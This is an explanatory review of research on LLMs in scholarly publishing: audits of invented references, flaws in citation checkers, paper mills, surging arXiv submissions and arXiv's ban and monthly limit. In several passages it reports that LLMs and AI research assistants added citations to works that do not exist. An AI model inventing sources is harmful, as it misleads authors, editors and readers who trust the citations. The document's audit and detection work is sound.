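Zhao and colleagues made the largest count, checking 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from four archives. arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) hold preprints, which are papers that researchers post online, usually before peer review. PubMed Central holds journal articles. Software searched for each title in two large databases. An LLM then removed entries that weren't academic works, and the researchers looked up the rest on Google Scholar.

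Some titles still had no match, but that doesn't prove they were invented. Researchers cited obscure theses and misspelled titles long before ChatGPT, and software misreads reference lists. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the share of unmatched titles before LLMs, which was fairly stable until late 2022, as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 references had no match in 2022 and 139 had none in 2025. The estimate would be 39 invented references per 10,000, but the method couldn't identify which of the 139 they were.

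By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trends continued through December, the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central because of its size.

The estimate assumes that ordinary errors stayed as common as before. If authors had started citing more material that the databases don't cover, the excess would include it. But the excess was larger in arXiv papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of LLM use, which a general change in citing habits wouldn't obviously explain. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this was when AI search tools and AI research assistants began adding citations themselves.

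Invented references are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match grew by only 0.1 points. The typical case is therefore a fairly normal paper with one or two bad references, which suggests carelessness more often than fraud. SSRN is a partial exception, since the share of papers with mostly unmatched references grew by two points there.

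Inexperienced authors and small teams were more likely to cite invented works. On arXiv, last authors whose papers cited invented works had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. Newcomers know the literature less well, and lone authors have no colleague to ask about an unfamiliar title.

Archives and journals catch few of these references. arXiv's moderators reject a disproportionate number of papers that contain them, but an estimated 78.8% of the invented references still get through. Zhao and colleagues also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. This figure may be slightly too high, because some unmatched references are real but obscure works that nobody had a reason to remove. Reviewers mostly judge the research itself, and few look up every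 reference.

### Why the counts differ

Topaz and colleagues audited 2.5 million biomedical papers from PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and February 2026, and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them. Zhao and colleagues put the number of invented references in PubMed Central at 8,140 for August 2025 alone.

Differences in method probably explain most of this gap. The Lancet audit could check only references that came with a DOI or PubMed number, about 97 million of 126 million, so it would miss invented references without one. It counted a reference as invented only if the number belonged to a different work and the title was in none of the major databases. Practical Neurology points out that the team estimated how many of its flags were correct but not how many invented references it missed. The audit's total is therefore a count of fairly certain cases, while Zhao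 and colleagues estimated how many invented references there are altogether.

The Lancet audit shows the trend better because it applied the same test to every year. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland.

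Other researchers have checked conference papers by hand. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found invented references in 20 papers at three large language-processing conferences in 2024 and in 275 papers, or 2.6% of the total, in 2025. At the last conference of 2025 the share was 3.7%. They searched by hand only for references that software couldn't match and stopped at the first invented one in each paper, so they counted papers rather than references. Denny and colleagues found no invented references in computing education before 2025. At the field's largest conference there were 3 in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one.

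| Audit | References covered | What counted as invented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million, in four archives | The rise in unmatched titles above the rate before LLMs | About 147,000 in 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues | 97 million with a DOI or PubMed number, in biomedicine | A number that belongs to another work, and a title in no database | 4,046 in 2,810 papers, 2023 to early 2026 |
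| Sakai and colleagues | 742,000, at language-processing conferences | No such work found by hand, or key details wrong | 295 papers, 2024 and 2025 |
| Denny and colleagues | 114,000, in computing education | Details that a person could show to be false | 30 in 14 papers, 2021 to early 2026 |
| İlter | 9,012, in 50 survey papers about LLMs | No matching publication found by hand | 13 in 4 papers, late 2025 to early 2026 |

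The rate per paper is also much higher than the rate per reference, because a paper has dozens of references and counts if even one is invented. If 0.4% of references were invented and scattered at random, about 15% of papers with 40 references would contain at least one.

### False alarms from reference checkers

İlter's audit corrects his own earlier work. In January 2026 he reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about LLMs could not be traced. In November, after a reader questioned the figures, he withdrew the claim and put the rate at 0.14%.

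The original software read the references from PDF files. When a PDF lost the space between a DOI and the web address after it, the software treated the two as one long code, failed to find it and recorded the reference as invented. It also read fragments of tables as citations, and extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. None of the 939 citations it had labelled phantoms was invented, and İlter automatically verified 652 of them as real works. The software had missed all 13 references that he judged to be inventions, nine of them in papers it had failed to read.

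This doesn't undermine Zhao and colleagues' estimate in the same way. Misread references would have been part of their baseline too, so they cancel out unless the software began making more mistakes after 2022. But İlter's 0.14% is well below their 0.39% for arXiv, even though one would expect heavy LLM use in his sample of papers about LLMs. Zhao and colleagues' estimate may be somewhat high, or İlter may have been stricter about what he counted as invented. His sample is also small, 11 of its 13 invented references come from just two papers, and no second person checked his verdicts.

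Journals that want to screen submissions face the same problem. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five free checkers on 104 references, 33 of them invented or otherwise faulty. The most sensitive checker, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged the fewest sound references, 20, but missed 15 of the faulty ones. If RefChecker performed like this on 1,000 references, four of them invented, an editor would have to look up about 500 real ones. Such a tool is useful to an author checking a single paper, but it can't justify an accusation.

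### Paper mills

A paper mill is a business that sells manuscripts or places on their author lists. Its customers are often doctors, academics and students who need publications for a promotion or a degree. Before LLMs, mills relied on hired writers and templates. A writer could take an article about one gene and one cancer, change both, and reuse the graphs. Other writers reworded published papers with software, which produced the tortured phrases that investigators later searched for. The mill sold the author positions, then found a journal or conference that would accept the paper, sometimes with an editor's help.

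In 2025 Reese Richardson and colleagues at Northwestern University reported in PNAS that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every year and a half, compared with about 15 years for all scientific articles. At one large journal, PLOS ONE, 45 editors had handled 1.3% of the articles but about 30% of those later retracted. Mills were growing quickly before ChatGPT, so LLMs can't be the main explanation for their rise.

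LLMs let paper mills write manuscripts at almost no cost. They also remove some of the evidence that exposed mills, because a model can write each manuscript differently, without shared templates or strange synonyms. Papers still have to be accepted, so a mill with friendly editors can still sell publication. Some customers may no longer need a mill, just as some students no longer need an essay mill.

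There is little evidence yet of how many paper-mill papers are written by language models. Anna Abalkina, who studies research integrity at the Free University of Berlin, said in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that her research has found an increase in preprints meant to raise citation counts, and many conference submissions that mills had offered for sale. Both findings hold whether people or language models wrote the papers.

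#### Formulaic papers from public data

Some mass-produced papers use real data. The US government publishes thousands of measurements from its health and nutrition survey, NHANES, that anyone can download. An author picks one factor, such as a vitamin level, and one disease, tests whether they are associated, and writes up the result. With 100 factors and 20 diseases, there are 2,000 possible papers. At the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would make about 100 of the pairs appear linked even if none really were.

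In a 2025 PLOS Biology study, Matt Spick of the University of Surrey and colleagues found an average of four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in about the first nine months of 2024. Of 28 reported links with depression, only 13 remained statistically significant after a standard correction for testing many pairs of variables.

An LLM can write both the analysis code and the text of these papers, and the timing is consistent with LLM use. But the number of papers doesn't show which authors used one, or which papers came from mills. A student with a statistics script could honestly produce a paper like this without knowing about the correction for multiple tests. That paper would do much the same harm to the literature, because a doctor reading about the supposed link can't tell that it was one of thousands of possible tests.

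### The surge in submissions

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the archive's own announcement. The latest total was a record.

Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, analysed the archive's monthly submission counts without trying to detect generated text. Submissions had grown by about 9% a year for three decades. Contaldi fitted this trend, adjusted for seasons and working days, and searched for dates when the growth rate changed. One change, in mid-2022, predated ChatGPT and was caused by the boom in AI research. Outside computer science, growth stayed at about 8% a year until late 2025. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* similarly found that most trends in scientific papers continued up to 2025.

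The other change came between December 2025 and February 2026, a few months after AI companies released models that could work on long tasks with little supervision. From then on, the number of papers outside computer science was 17% above its trend. Mathematics grew most, from 3,945 papers in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later.

A few people flooding the archive would be one explanation, but it doesn't fit mathematics well. The number of papers $P$ depends on the number of different authors $A$, the average number of papers per author $n$ and the average number of authors per paper $a$:

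$$P=\frac{A\,n}{a}$$

Between the two Septembers, $A$ rose from 8,267 to 13,536, $n$ rose from 1.11 to 1.27, and $a$ fell from 2.33 to 2.09. About two-thirds of the growth came from the increase in the number of authors.

Single-author papers also rose from 29% to 37% of mathematics papers between the two Septembers. Over the first nine months of the year, their number grew by 70% in mathematics and 71% in condensed matter physics. It grew by 44% in quantitative biology, even though the field's total output fell. The share of single-author papers didn't increase in experimental particle physics, where papers report measurements by large teams.

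#### Why this is not a count of ghostwritten papers

The pattern fits the idea that agents made papers much faster to produce in fields where research can be done entirely at a desk. With Contaldi's own paper, for example, an agent given about 60 instructions collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours, as the paper discloses. Contaldi thinks the same work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

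The counts don't show what the model did in any other paper. A mathematician might have had an agent search for a counterexample, check a proof, type up ten years of notes or produce the whole paper. The first three uses would add genuine results to the archive and would not be ghostwriting. The growth in single-author papers also has several possible explanations. Professors may be giving agents work that they used to give to doctoral students, or people without collaborators may be posting papers for the first time. The metadata can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't record career stage.

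The link with agents also rests on timing and on differences between fields. A survey cited by Contaldi found that mathematicians used a popular coding agent less than other scientists did. This counts against the explanation, although mathematicians may have used other tools. An unrelated change in early 2026 could have produced the same pattern, but Contaldi knows of no such change.

### Do researchers who use LLMs publish more?

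Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether individual researchers write more papers when they use LLMs, which counts for a whole archive can't show. Their *Science* paper, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, covers 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024. The team treated a researcher as an LLM user from the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts. Users then posted 36% more papers than similar researchers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN.

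Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, objected that this way of dating adoption would produce a rise even if LLMs had no effect. If a detector flags each paper with probability $p$, the chance that it flags at least one of the $n$ papers that a researcher posts in a month is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 15%, the chance of at least one flag is 15% in a month with one paper and 48% in a month with four, so the first flag tends to come in a busy month. The month before it must have no flags, so it tends to have fewer papers than average. If papers appear at random around a steady average, the expected output in that month is only $1-p$, or 85%, of normal. A return to normal then looks like an 18% increase.

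Renault and colleagues tested this on real arXiv data by replacing the LLM detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find". Output appeared to rise by about 45% after the first flag, compared with 43% with a detector. The method also showed a rise of about 12% in data from before ChatGPT existed.

In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), Kusumegi and colleagues accepted that the distortion exists but argued that it is too small to explain their result. They identified LLM users from their 2023 papers, then compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022, so the month in which a user was first flagged no longer mattered. Output rose by 17%, or by 25% with a stricter detector setting, and the same test on older data showed no rise. This comparison has no control group, so the rise may include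 growth that affected everyone. A more cautious test with a control group found a rise of about 7%, which they regard as a minimum.

Researchers who use LLMs probably published more, but by much less than the original estimate of 36% to 60%. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that LLMs caused even the smaller increase, since ambitious researchers may publish more and adopt new tools sooner. The data also end well before agents became common.

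An increase in the number of papers doesn't necessarily mean more good ones. In the original study, complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among papers with them. Editors can no longer rely on polished writing as a sign of careful work.

### arXiv's ban and its monthly limit

arXiv doesn't use peer review, but volunteer moderators check that submissions are suitable. In October 2025 its computer science section began requiring review articles and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere first, as The Decoder reported.

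In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs that section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check an LLM's output. The examples 404 Media quotes include invented references and leftover comments from the model, such as a reminder to replace sample numbers with real ones. After the ban, a reputable journal or conference must accept an author's papers before arXiv will. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that this condition applies in some cases, typically for three papers. All co-authors who agreed to the submission normally share responsibility. arXiv would leave a collaboration of thousands to find and punish the person who posted the paper.

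Abalkina welcomed the ban as a measure against paper mills. Richardson doubted that arXiv could enforce it, because staff would have to judge every case and answer appeals. He warned that authors have little reason to check their references if arXiv punishes only a few. His concern about enforcement is reasonable, because Zhao and colleagues estimated that arXiv gained 3,353 invented references in August 2025. That would be almost 1,700 papers if each affected paper had two.

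The ban may also catch people who made a small mistake. Sakai and colleagues advise against automatic penalties because authors can pick up invented references from Google Scholar or reference managers. A single reference with the wrong authors seems too little evidence for a year's ban. A chatbot's comment to the user left in the text is much better evidence that nobody read the paper.

From October 2026 arXiv also limits each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while the archive improves its moderation, and reports that September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support requests. The limit is far easier to enforce than the ban because it doesn't require detecting AI or proving misconduct. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that co-authors can get round it by taking turns to submit, since it applies only to the submitter.

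Avasthi (2026) objects that, under the limit, how much science enters the record depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. Rejected papers also count towards the limit of two. The limit delays an honest researcher who has three good results in a month but doesn't affect someone who generates one worthless paper a month.

Contaldi expects the limit to have little effect in mathematics, because most of the extra papers come from people who post one or two. The limit could have affected at most 23.5% of the mathematics papers in September 2026, because no more than that share had an author with three or more papers that month. By 23 October, arXiv had received 31,672 papers that month, compared with 27,692 in all of October 2025, and the daily rate was no lower than in September.
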